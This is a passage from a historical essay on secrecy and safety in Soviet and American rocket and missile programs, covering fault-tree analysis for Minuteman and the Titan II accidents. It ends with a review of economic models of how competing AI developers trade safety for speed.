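**Bondarenko and Apollo 1.** Oberg makes a stronger claim about Valentin Bondarenko, a cosmonaut trainee who died on 23 March 1961, less than three weeks before Gagarin's flight. Bondarenko was finishing a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber. After removing some medical sensors, he cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool and threw it away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate and caught fire, and in the oxygen-rich air the flames spread to his clothes almost at once. The doctor on duty could not open the hatch until he had released the air pressure holding it shut, which took at least several minutes. Bondarenko died in hospital that day after repeating that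 nobody else was to blame.

He was generous to blame himself, but too harsh. He made a small mistake in a room where someone had combined alcohol, a hot plate and extra oxygen, and where nobody could open the door quickly. The Soviet government kept his death secret until the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov described it in the newspaper Izvestiya in 1986.

In January 1967 a fire in the pure-oxygen cabin of Apollo 1 killed the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a ground test. Oberg points out that this cabin also contained material that burned easily in oxygen, and that it had no quick-release hatch or effective firefighting equipment. He suggests that knowing about Bondarenko might have been enough to prevent the Apollo 1 fire.

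This is possible but unproven. Engineers did not need a Soviet accident to tell them that things burn fiercely in oxygen, which is a standard school chemistry demonstration. For a warning to save the astronauts, NASA would have had to see a fire in a training chamber as relevant to its spacecraft, change the cabin or hatch because of it, and change them enough. If each of these steps had an even chance, the warning would have prevented the deaths with a probability of

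0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. The even chances are only an illustration. A real death might have persuaded managers who had ignored the chemistry, so the true figure could be higher. But even a one in eight chance of saving three lives would have justified some embarrassment for the Soviet space program.

Khrushchev had the power to order this kind of disclosure in 1961, and he seems to have favored it, at least in retirement. After the Soyuz 11 deaths in 1971, he said that the government should announce the cause so that scientists could prevent a repetition, and that it should inform the United States.

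Oberg has a better case with the first spacewalk, in March 1965. The cosmonaut nearly died because he had so much trouble holding on and moving about outside the spacecraft, but Soviet officials described the walk as easy. In mid-1966 an American astronaut ran into the same difficulties and was nearly lost. This time the Soviets had given out false information, rather than just staying silent, about something NASA was about to try. But Oberg quotes nobody at NASA saying that the Soviet accounts influenced its plans.

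On 18 March 1980 a crew at the Plesetsk cosmodrome, north of Moscow, was fuelling a Vostok-2M, a descendant of the R-7, when the rocket exploded. The fire killed 44 people, and four more died in hospital. The rocket type had flown for 16 years with only one failure in flight, and investigators were under political pressure to protect the factory that built it. They blamed the crew, many of whom were dead, concluding that one of them had ignited material soaked in liquid oxygen through some unauthorised action, although more than four-fifths of the surviving eyewitnesses had said that the first explosion came from the rocket's upper stage.

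Another Vostok-2M took off from a neighbouring pad 78 days after the explosion. In July 1981, a crew narrowly escaped a second accident, and engineers found that the rocket's filters had been wrongly designed with lead solder, which could make hydrogen peroxide explode on contact. In its review of Chertok's memoir, Fourmilab states flatly that the wrong solder killed the 48. A 1999 inquiry called it the probable cause, which is safer wording because nobody could confirm which type of filter the destroyed rocket carried.

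Pravda reported the 1980 launch as a success. The public first heard of the explosion in September 1989, when the government opened Plesetsk to foreign journalists and gave the number of dead as 50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Space Accident Told*. By then engineers had known about the solder for eight years, so publicity did not help them find the fault, though it may have helped to clear the crew's name. The engineers learned about the solder through fly-fix-fly again, from a near miss that nearly killed more people.

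Wrong information probably did more harm in this case than missing information. Everyone launching the next Vostok-2M knew that the previous one had exploded, but anyone who believed the official finding had no reason to check the filters. Secrecy kept victims' families, journalists and foreign engineers from questioning that finding.

The R-16 inquiry was just as secret, yet it identified a design fault as well as the crew's mistake. Brezhnev's promise not to punish anyone may have helped, but his investigators also had better evidence, including the switches in the bunker and the surviving engines. Two inquiries are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

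### American secrecy about nuclear weapons

The United States was more open than the Soviet Union about its space launches. According to Oberg, Soviet newspapers regularly made fun of American launch delays, which they could do only because the Americans did not hide them. The Soviet press did not admit to a similar delay with a cosmonaut on board until 1983, when Vladimir Shatalov revealed that officials had called off a launch in 1969 while he was waiting inside Soyuz 4.

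American officials were much less open about accidents with nuclear weapons. *Accidents and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) reviews the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of these accidents, which included bombs that burned, fell from aircraft or crashed with them. The US Air Force handled the weapons, while engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, were responsible for making them safe. Senior Air Force officers were sure that the weapons were already safe and resented civilians who said otherwise. After a while, the Air Force no longer told Sandia about every accident.

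These engineers had security clearances and a professional duty to study the danger, so the usual reason for military secrecy, to keep information from an enemy, did not apply. Withholding information from them was the same kind of failure as refusing to name the poison to the doctors at Tyuratam. The doctors got their answer within hours or days, but the engineers went on working with incomplete records.

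The missing reports mattered because a nuclear weapon could be dangerous in more than one way. Officials often reassured people that a weapon was "one-point safe", meaning that there was almost no chance of a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off at a single point. Sandia's engineers also worried about electrical faults, which a one-point safe weapon could still have. In a burning bomber, solder could melt and connect a weapon's batteries to its firing circuit. The explosive would then go off in the proper pattern, as if someone had dropped the bomb deliberately.

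Melted insulation had joined wires in the R-16 in much the same way. To find such faults in advance, engineers need to know what fires and crashes have done to real wiring, so they lost useful evidence each time the Air Force left out an accident. The evidence for actual harm is weak here too, since none of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Wellerstein's account is also second-hand, because he is summarising Schlosser's research.

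Wellerstein explains the officers' confidence using the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who build a technology know how it can fail, so they have some doubts. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies have the most doubts. The most confident people are between these two groups. They are committed to the technology and see its results, but don't know how much uncertainty its builders have left out.

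Nedelin fits this description well. He had spent more than a decade with missiles, as a customer and commander, and he trusted the R-16 enough to sit beside it. Yangel fits it less well, because he was the missile's chief designer and also wanted to go on. But he had not designed the control system, and he too depended on what others told him about it.

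## How the US Air Force came to analyse hazards before launch

American missile programs of the 1950s divided responsibility for safety much as the R-16 program did. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson writes that each designer and manager on the Atlas and Titan ICBMs answered for the reliability of his own part, and nobody had the job of checking what the parts might do together. The Air Force began to change this in 1961 and 1962, while preparing Minuteman, a new missile that would stand ready to launch for years. Its engineers developed a method that could have exposed the danger in resetting the R-16's sequencer. The method did much less to protect people who worked around the Titan II, which used propellants like the R-16's.

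### Atlas F and the first requirements

The Atlas F was a liquid-fuelled ICBM kept in an underground silo. Within eighteen months of the fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during tests. Leveson, a professor at MIT, points out that the Air Force had usually blamed its accidents on pilot error, which could not explain the loss of missiles that had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early missile losses to faults in design, operations and management.

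The Air Force wrote its first safety requirements for missile contractors before these explosions, so the explosions can't have been the reason for the new method. The Atlas F squadrons entered service in the last months of 1962, and the four explosions followed in 1963 and 1964. The explosions probably helped to win over doubters.

| Date | Requirement | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 1960 | Directive 5030.15 | Safety studies of nuclear weapon systems |
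| 1962 | Exhibit 62-41 | The Air Force's ballistic missiles |
| 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | Air Force systems in general |
| 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | Systems of all the armed services |
| 15 July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | A system safety program for military projects |

The dates from 1962 to 1966 are the usual ones in histories of the field. The 1966 date is more certain because it appears on the cover of the standard's first revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977).

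*History of System Safety* (2018) dates the concept of system safety to the 1940s, and Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, credits aerospace engineers of the 1950s with developing it. Minuteman was the first weapon whose contracts required a formal system safety program, so when the R-16 burned in October 1960, no American missile had such a program either. The Air Force's lead over the Soviet missile forces consisted of a directive on nuclear weapons and some ideas that it had not yet written into a contract.

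### The worry about Minuteman

The Minuteman missile burned solid fuel, which was always loaded, so it could launch almost at once. The Air Force planned to put 600 of these missiles in unattended silos. Officers in underground control centres would fire them in squadrons of 50, within two minutes of an order, by sending coded signals through buried cables.

In 1961 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, pressed the Air Force about the missile's flexibility and safety. The Air Force gave the question to a committee under James Fletcher, an engineer from industry, with members from Harvard, Bell Telephone Laboratories, the RAND Corporation and the CIA. In a secret report of 27 September 1961, the committee wrote that the risks of missile systems were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies". Its engineers added that the only effective test for accidental launches would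 be the 600 armed missiles standing ready in the north-central United States. The report survives in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee* files.

The committee found several dangers without waiting for an accident. One was in a decoder in each silo, which would pass on a launch command only if it received the right code. The code had 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible values, but the decoder reset itself after a wrong signal and could check about ten signals a second. If a fault fed it random signals, it would check 262,144 of them in a little over seven hours. The engineers estimated that this would probably trigger a launch within about 15 hours.

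A fault still had to produce the signals first, and other safeguards stood in the way, so Minuteman was not 15 hours away from launching itself. As a simple fix, the committee proposed that the decoder wait at least a minute after a wrong code before accepting another. The same number of attempts would then take 182 days, long enough for somebody to notice.

Minuteman missiles could also be left in a dangerous state, like the R-16's sequencer, which the crew had left in its post-launch position after a test. If one control centre ordered a launch and another cancelled it, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further order could fire them. Someone had to visit every silo to return the missiles to normal, and some control centres might not know that the missiles were primed. The committee wanted the system to reset itself after a short delay. It also found a dangerous defect in the alerting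 system for the Air Force's nuclear bombers, which it had not been asked to examine.

The Fletcher Committee noted that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. The R-16 fire fits this pattern, though nothing in the report suggests that the members knew about it.

They also distrusted the tiny probabilities that the program quoted for an accidental launch. They thought the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst way for the system to fail was much higher than any of these figures. The calculations also usually assumed that events were independent, which is doubtful for the actions of people in similar situations. The committee gave the example of aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers, which come in spurts.

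The Air Force was still under schedule pressure. The first missile was due in July 1962, and once the first wing of 150 was complete, a new one was to follow every three months. A major design change could take two years. The Ballistic Systems Division, which ran the program, was therefore reluctant to recommend changes. The committee complained that it could have had all its safety features two or three years earlier if anyone had asked for them when the design began.

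The committee also settled for less than it wanted. The safest arrangement it considered was a guard post beside each silo, where an officer would have to close a switch to enable the missile. The division objected that this would double the five-year cost of operating the missiles. The committee instead recommended a remote version, the launch enable system, because the Air Force could fit it to the first wing.

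Several of a squadron's safety rules could not take effect until it had all its missiles, and the committee called the period before then extremely dangerous. The Air Force put the first Minutemen on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, before their squadron was complete. Like Nedelin, who wanted to launch before a public holiday, its commanders were in a hurry, but the crisis gave them a much better reason.

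### How a fault tree works

The Ballistic Systems Division had asked Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, to study how Minuteman might fail. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, completed its own study of the launch controls on 15 September 1962. Bell's engineers devised the fault tree for it. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which dates from about 1963 and covers a later version of Minuteman, reprints their explanation of the fault tree.

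They began with a domestic hot-water tank. The unwanted event, F, is that the tank bursts. For this to happen, the relief valve that lets out excess pressure must fail (A). The heating must also stay on, because the thermometer fails (B), the controller fails (C) or the gas valve sticks open (D). An AND gate joins events that must all be true together, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition gives

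F = A × (B + C + D).

If the events are independent, the probability that two of them both happen is the product of their probabilities. The probability that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B),

which is close to the plain sum when both are small. Suppose each of the four parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. The tank then bursts with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.03, or 3 in 10,000. Removing the relief valve would raise this to about 3 in 100, a hundred times higher.

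The order of the failures also matters. If the heating sticks on while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement and the owner shuts off the gas. If the valve has already failed, nobody gets a warning. The tank is therefore in most danger when a rarely needed part has broken without anyone noticing.

Bell's engineers worked out how much inspection helps. Take two devices that must both fail to cause an accident, with average times between failures of *m*₁ and *m*₂, both much longer than the period *T* under study. Suppose inspectors divide the period into *n* equal intervals and check one device at the end of each, repairing it if necessary, while failures of the other stay hidden. The probability that both devices are broken at once is then about

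*T*² / (*m*₁ × *m*₂) × ½ (1 + 1/*n*).

With one interval, inspection does not reduce the risk, because the check comes at the end. Two intervals cut the risk by a quarter, and ten cut it by 45 per cent. Constant inspection of one device can only halve the risk, because the other may already have failed. The result is the same whether the inspected device is the more or the less reliable one. On the R-16's pad, men had to check the separation membranes by listening and sniffing.

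Multiplying probabilities can also produce a badly wrong answer if one fault appears in two places in the tree. Suppose an accident needs two conditions. The first holds if A or B fails, and the second if A and C both fail. With a 1 per cent chance for each fault, simple multiplication gives

(0.01 + 0.01) × (0.01 × 0.01) = 2 in a million.

But whenever A and C have both failed, the first condition also holds, because A's failure is enough to meet it. The true probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 in a million, which is fifty times higher. Boeing warned its partners that this mistake always makes the result of an AND gate look too safe, and told them to simplify the logic before putting in numbers. The engineers of the N1 moon rocket had a similar problem, since one fire could stop engines that seemed independent.

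For Minuteman, Bell defined an accidental launch as any unwanted ignition of the first stage, even if the silo door stayed shut and the missile exploded in place. Nearly every route to such an event passed through an AND gate that included the safety switch of the launch enable system, the one Fletcher's group had asked for, so other faults on those routes could cause a launch only if the switch was also armed. The designers had made the switch arm itself if its equipment failed, so that an enemy could not disable a squadron by damaging the cables. The switch's own branch of the tree therefore consisted mostly of OR gates, and any one of many faults could arm it. The tree let the Air Force judge how much safety it was giving up to keep the missiles usable after an attack.

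Seven contractors had to analyse their own equipment using fault trees, meet monthly and send quarterly results to a company that combined them. They had to find the probability of an unwanted launch, identify the faults that contributed most to it and recommend changes. Bell's engineers warned against placing "implicit faith" in the numbers, which they considered more useful for finding weak points than for proving that the missile was safe.

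### A fault tree for the R-16

The following tree is the author's reconstruction from accounts of the fire, not a Soviet document. The unwanted event, F, is that the second-stage engine starts on the pad while the tanks are full. It needs all three of these conditions:

- **M:** the second-stage membranes are open.
- **P:** the missile has electrical power.
- **The starting valve, VO-8, receives current.** This can happen in two ways:
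  - **S and B:** the sequencer passes the valve's contact (S), and no circuit blocks the command (B).
  - **W:** damaged wiring or a faulty device sends current to the valve by another route.

In Bell's notation,

F = M × P × (S × B + W).

According to Siddiqi's account, the designers never built a blocking circuit, so B was true from the start and can be left out of the calculation. For illustration, we can give each of the other four events a 1 per cent chance of happening by accident in a given hour.

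| Situation | What remains of the tree | Probability of ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Membranes closed, power off | M × P × (S + W) | About 2 in a million |
| Crew has opened the membranes and connected the batteries | S + W | About 2 in 100 |
| Crew moves the sequencer past the contact | Nothing | Certain |

As the crew carried out each of these normal steps, one condition became true and dropped out of the equation. Together they made an accidental start ten thousand times more likely, although nothing had broken. With two conditions gone, the engineers needed to ask what could still send current to VO-8. Tracing the sequencer's contacts from its post-launch position back to zero would have shown them.

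The tree also shows a danger that the official inquiry's main remedies would not have removed. Resetting the sequencer before connecting the batteries would have made S harmless, and a blocking circuit would have removed B, but neither would have affected W. The evening before the fire, the missile's electrical system had set off explosive charges without a command, so 1 per cent was probably far too low for W. Once the batteries were live, a single wiring fault could have caused ignition even if nobody had touched the sequencer, so the only complete protection for the crew was to clear the pad before then.

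Multiplying the probabilities may also be wrong here for the reason Boeing gave. The R-16's faulty control equipment could burst a membrane by mistake and perhaps also send stray current to a valve. If M and W shared a cause, the estimate of 2 in a million was too low even before the crew opened anything.

But a fault tree drawn strictly by the rules for Minuteman could have omitted the R-16's fatal step. Boeing defined a fault as a malfunction and excluded human intervention, and its analysis started from a system "properly connected and properly operated". The sequencer reset was a planned action by the crew, and every device involved worked as designed. Boeing's rules did include a symbol for events expected in normal operation, so a careful analyst could have put the reset into the tree. Contractors also had to look for unsafe conditions that test equipment might leave behind, but only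 if that equipment had failed, whereas a successful test left the R-16's sequencer in the wrong place.

Timing would have been a bigger obstacle. The State Commission did not decide when to do the reset until the afternoon of the fire. A fault tree drawn during the summer would have treated movement of the sequencer as an unlikely fault, and somebody would have had to redraw it that afternoon. Redrawing it was possible, because a tree with five events fits on one sheet of paper, but it required an accurate wiring diagram. The only diagram at the site was reportedly a rough draft. The analysis would have been more useful combined with a ban on late changes to procedures, like the one Korolev imposed for Vostok.

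Leveson argues that nobody can tell whether a spacecraft is safe by examining a single valve. An engineer can say how reliably the valve opens when it should, but whether opening is dangerous depends on everything around it. She gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors and software both worked as specified but together shut down the descent engines. In her 2011 book she writes that blaming accidents on failed parts was reasonable for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past, but that software made it unreasonable. The R-16 was an electromechanical missile without software, and it burned because a reliable valve opened on command, which suggests that the problem is older.

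### Why the Air Force changed first

The simplest explanation is that an accidental Minuteman launch could have started a nuclear war, so waiting to learn from one was too dangerous. The evidence for this is good, because the Fletcher Committee gave it as a reason in a secret report, which did not need to appeal to the public. But the same reasoning applies to the R-16, which was also built to carry a nuclear warhead.

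The early R-16s, though, normally lay in hangars with empty tanks, and a short circuit can't launch a missile that has no fuel. Minuteman was always fuelled, and only switches, codes and cables prevented a launch, so its engineers had to work out how those might fail. The Air Force may therefore have adopted prior hazard analysis mainly because of the kind of missile it was building. That would also explain why Soviet engineers analysed failures in advance for Vostok, where a mistake would kill a cosmonaut, but not for a test missile.

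Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) also uses the properties of industries and systems to explain why different safety approaches suit them. She notes elsewhere that builders of airliners and nuclear power stations changed their designs slowly and could learn from long experience. Missile designers kept introducing untried technology and had few chances to test it. This gave missile programs a good reason to adopt hazard analysis before other industries did, but it doesn't explain why the American program did so and the Soviet one didn't.

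The Air Force put its silos among American farms and towns, whereas the R-16 first flew from a remote range in Kazakhstan. The safety of people near the silos played some part in the Air Force's analysis, since the committee asked what a silo fire might do to the warhead. But if their safety had been the main concern, the Air Force would presumably have started with its liquid-fuelled missiles, which were more likely to explode in their silos. Its first large analysis dealt with unwanted launches, which would have most endangered people in the Soviet Union.

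American contractors do the work their contracts pay for, so once several companies were building one missile, the Air Force had to put safety analysis in writing if it wanted their results to fit together. This explains why the new method took the form of standards and plans, but not why the Air Force wanted it. The Soviet government could have ordered the same analysis by decree. Congress seems to have had little role in starting the change, since the pressure in 1961 came from the Secretary of Defense. Its role was clearer in 1967, when senators questioned NASA's leaders about the Apollo 1 fire. NASA afterwards commissioned General Electric, among others, to write safety procedures, and hired Jerome Lederer to run a safety program modelled partly on the Air Force's.

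American newspapers, unlike Soviet ones, could report a missile explosion, and public embarrassment may have made American officials more willing to spend money on safety. But this embarrassment was probably not essential, since Fletcher's group worked in secret and the Air Force set it up in July 1961, a year before the first Minuteman was due to enter service.

The clearest organisational difference is that the Air Force let outsiders examine Minuteman. Most members of the Fletcher Committee didn't work for the companies building the missile and weren't responsible for its schedule, yet they had access to its designs and could question its managers. The R-16's State Commission had nobody in that position. But the Fletcher Committee could only make recommendations, and it depended on McNamara and the Air Force's civilian leaders to act on them.

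The United States could also tolerate a delay better, because it already had Atlas while the Soviet Union had only a handful of R-7s. This might explain some of the Soviet haste in the program as a whole, but it is a poor excuse for the decisions on the pad, where a few minutes' thought about the sequencer would have been enough to prevent the disaster.

### Accidents after the change

The Air Force continued to use fly-fix-fly. In the early 1960s its Directorate of Aerospace Safety was still sending designers short notes about faults that had turned up in use. One dealt with O-rings, the rubber loops that seal joints in a missile's plumbing. Many seals had failed because workers had cut the rings by rolling them over sharp corners during installation, and some of these failures had caused extreme danger and the loss of expensive equipment. The Directorate advised designers to round off the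 corners. Another note described valves that crews had to replace repeatedly at the new missile sites. An analyst might have predicted that the O-rings would be cut, but the problem was much easier to notice once the seals leaked.

The closest American counterpart to the R-16 was the Titan II. According to the historian David Stumpf in a collection from the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025), it burned storable, hypergolic propellants and could respond about as fast as Minuteman but was more cumbersome. It stood fuelled in its silo for long periods, which the early R-16 could not do.

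On 9 August 1965, a fire broke out in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, while workers were modifying it. The Air Force had removed the warhead but left the missile in place with full tanks. The missile did not explode, but 53 of the 55 men in the silo died, most of them from smoke and lack of oxygen. Investigators concluded that a welder had probably damaged a hydraulic hose and ignited the fluid.

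The death toll was well over half that of the R-16 fire, in a country that had required safety analysis of its missiles for three years. The Air Force had put its greatest effort into preventing an accidental launch, which would have been the worst accident for the world, but these men died from a common industrial danger that a fault tree for accidental launch would not have covered. Somebody needed to ask what would happen if a fire started while 55 people were inside a deep shaft with few ways out. Asking that requires no mathematics, but it is as much a part of prior hazard analysis as Bell's equations are.

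The new method came late for the Titan II. The missile first flew in March 1962, after its engineers had settled most of the design. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety in the early stages of a project. After that they can add protective equipment and rules, but these usually cost more and work less well.

The Air Force still relied on rules on 18 September 1980, when a technician working on a Titan II near Damascus, also in Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket. The socket fell more than 20 metres, bounced and tore a hole in the first stage's fuel tank. Fuel leaked into the silo for about eight and a half hours before the missile exploded. The blast killed one airman, David Livingston, and injured 21 other people. It also threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

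By then MIL-STD-882 was eleven years old. A dropped tool is among the easiest accidents to foresee, yet a missile that a single dropped socket could destroy had stood in Arkansas since the early 1960s. A standard for new projects does little for an old design unless somebody is willing to pay to rebuild or retire it.

The new method's effect is hard to measure. Neither country is known to have launched a nuclear-armed ICBM by accident, so the record can't show whether Minuteman's fault trees prevented one. Leveson writes that by about 2000 she had become discouraged, because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blames methods that had hardly changed even though the machines had changed. The best evidence for prior analysis is modest. Before any armed Minuteman stood in a silo, Fletcher's engineers found a decoder that could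 trigger a launch after some hours of random signals.

Another difference between Damascus and the R-16 fire had little to do with fault trees. At Damascus, the Air Force had hours of warning and had moved nearly everyone away from the silo. Livingston died because he had gone back in, on orders, to check conditions inside.

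## What models of technology races predict about safety

The R-16's managers gave up precautions partly because they wanted to fly it before their customer came to prefer a rival missile. Researchers have tried to calculate how much safety a competitor will give up in that position. Their models give a clear reason to expect less caution when rivals are close, but the results conflict on whether rivals should know each other's progress. The models only partly explain the R-16 fire, because the step that started it saved no time.

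### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

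A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, the loss it feels when a rival wins. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To win, the runner-up has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. That is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It therefore overtakes only if

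*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ / *e*.

So the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by its rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. More precautions would lead the runner-up to gamble and win, while fewer would add danger without any benefit, since the leader is already winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster 80 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.4, which still leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also arrive at it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a special case of a more general model.

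Only the lead matters here. Two brilliant teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all, and neither do two poor ones.

### When rivals know each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. They let each capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than the speed a team gains by dropping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

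| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut precautions if their capabilities are close.

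The last row is an exception to the pattern. Even the strongest possible team takes only two-thirds of full precautions if it doesn't know its rival's capability, whereas a team that knows it leads by 0.5 takes all of them. The warning in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too broad. Ignorance of all capabilities, including a team's own, is never worse than the alternatives in this model, but it is the hardest condition to arrange because most teams know something about their own abilities.

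Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the conclusion further by adding luck. In the 2013 model the higher score always wins. In theirs, the first team wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *k* is a team's capability minus its safety and *m* measures how decisive the race is. If a team leads by 0.1, it wins 65 per cent of the time when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent of the time when *m* is 50. When luck plays a large part, cutting precautions buys only a slightly better chance, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge below an *m* of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

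They use the missile race as an example. They date Khrushchev's boast about producing missiles like sausages to October 1957, three years before his speech at the United Nations. They say the US Air Force believed it was far behind and built missiles in a hurry, which it might not have done if the Soviet Union had credibly shown what it had. But credible disclosure would have revealed how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, which Khrushchev wanted to hide. The example also shows that the United States built more missiles, not that it took fewer precautions with them.

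The Soviet side fits the theory less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a country that knows it is far behind to develop safely, because hurrying would be futile. Soviet leaders knew how few R-7s they had, yet the R-16's managers hurried. Perhaps they thought the gap was small enough to close. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, allows for another explanation. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

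### Races in which rivals can slow down

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. A team that knows a rival's capability can tell how close the race is, but it cannot respond if the rival slows down. In newer models, competitors can observe and respond to each other, so openness has a different effect.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. Each step forward raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise all future profits by 3 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but at a 5 per cent risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

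If each firm can immediately see when the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the risk exceeds the gain. If detection is too slow, they may continue until disaster is certain. But faster detection can also do harm when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first, so a modest improvement in transparency can destroy an arrangement to stop, and a larger one can then restore it.

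The same economists published a second model that September, after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

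If both firms slow down to match safety research, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a firm slows down alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is more, because its rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these losses are 0.5 and 1. What happens depends on how they compare with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

- **Below 0.5**, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because racing pays better even than slowing down together.
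- **Between 0.5 and 1**, both racing and slowing down are stable. Each firm would prefer a joint slowdown, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- **Above 1**, slowing down is stable, and racing at every stage is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Secrecy matters in the middle range. If a firm can hide its progress for four months, it can race during that time and build a lead equal to two months at full speed before its rival finds out. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to race, so Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress. This is close to the opposite of the 2013 advice, and their assumption that rivals react to each other over time is more realistic. But their model still has two firms that know the rate of disaster at each stage, which nobody at Tyuratam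 knew.

The number of competitors also affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms enter, each moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, highlights the more hopeful result that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too.

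### Knowledge of accidents

None of these results justifies hiding an accident. In the 2013 model, a disaster happens once, at the end of the race, and nobody learns from it. Armstrong and colleagues left out near misses and failed tests, so their warning applies only to knowledge of capabilities.

The Soviet government kept secrets about both its capability and its accidents. The number of ICBMs it had was a secret about capability. The accident information included the fact that a stepping switch could start an engine on its way back to zero. A Soviet engineer could have told American designers about this without revealing the R-16's range or how many there were. The two kinds of information overlap somewhat, because news of an explosion also reveals that somebody was testing something. The CIA's analysts worked out from the 1960 explosion that a new type of missile had probably blown up.

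In the 2013 model, knowing the cause of an accident would reduce the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety, since a team that knows which switch is dangerous can avoid it without a long investigation. Suppose each unit of safety requires giving up half a unit of capability instead of a whole one. The derivation above then gives the leader safety of 2Δ / *e*, so with full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2 while giving up the same amount of capability as before.

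Two other kinds of information can make a race safer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores precautions may be found out, and then earns nothing because customers avoid its product. This requires knowing how a rival behaves rather than how capable it is. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries with it.

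### Spending safety research on speed

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which a safety breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged. Every developer learns how to make its existing system safer, but each then builds a more powerful and riskier one to outcompete the others, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

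The 2013 model has no such effect, probably because success is worth the same however capable the winning system is. Trager and his co-authors assume that a developer who takes more risk and avoids disaster ends up with a better product, so it can trade the safety it has gained for better performance.

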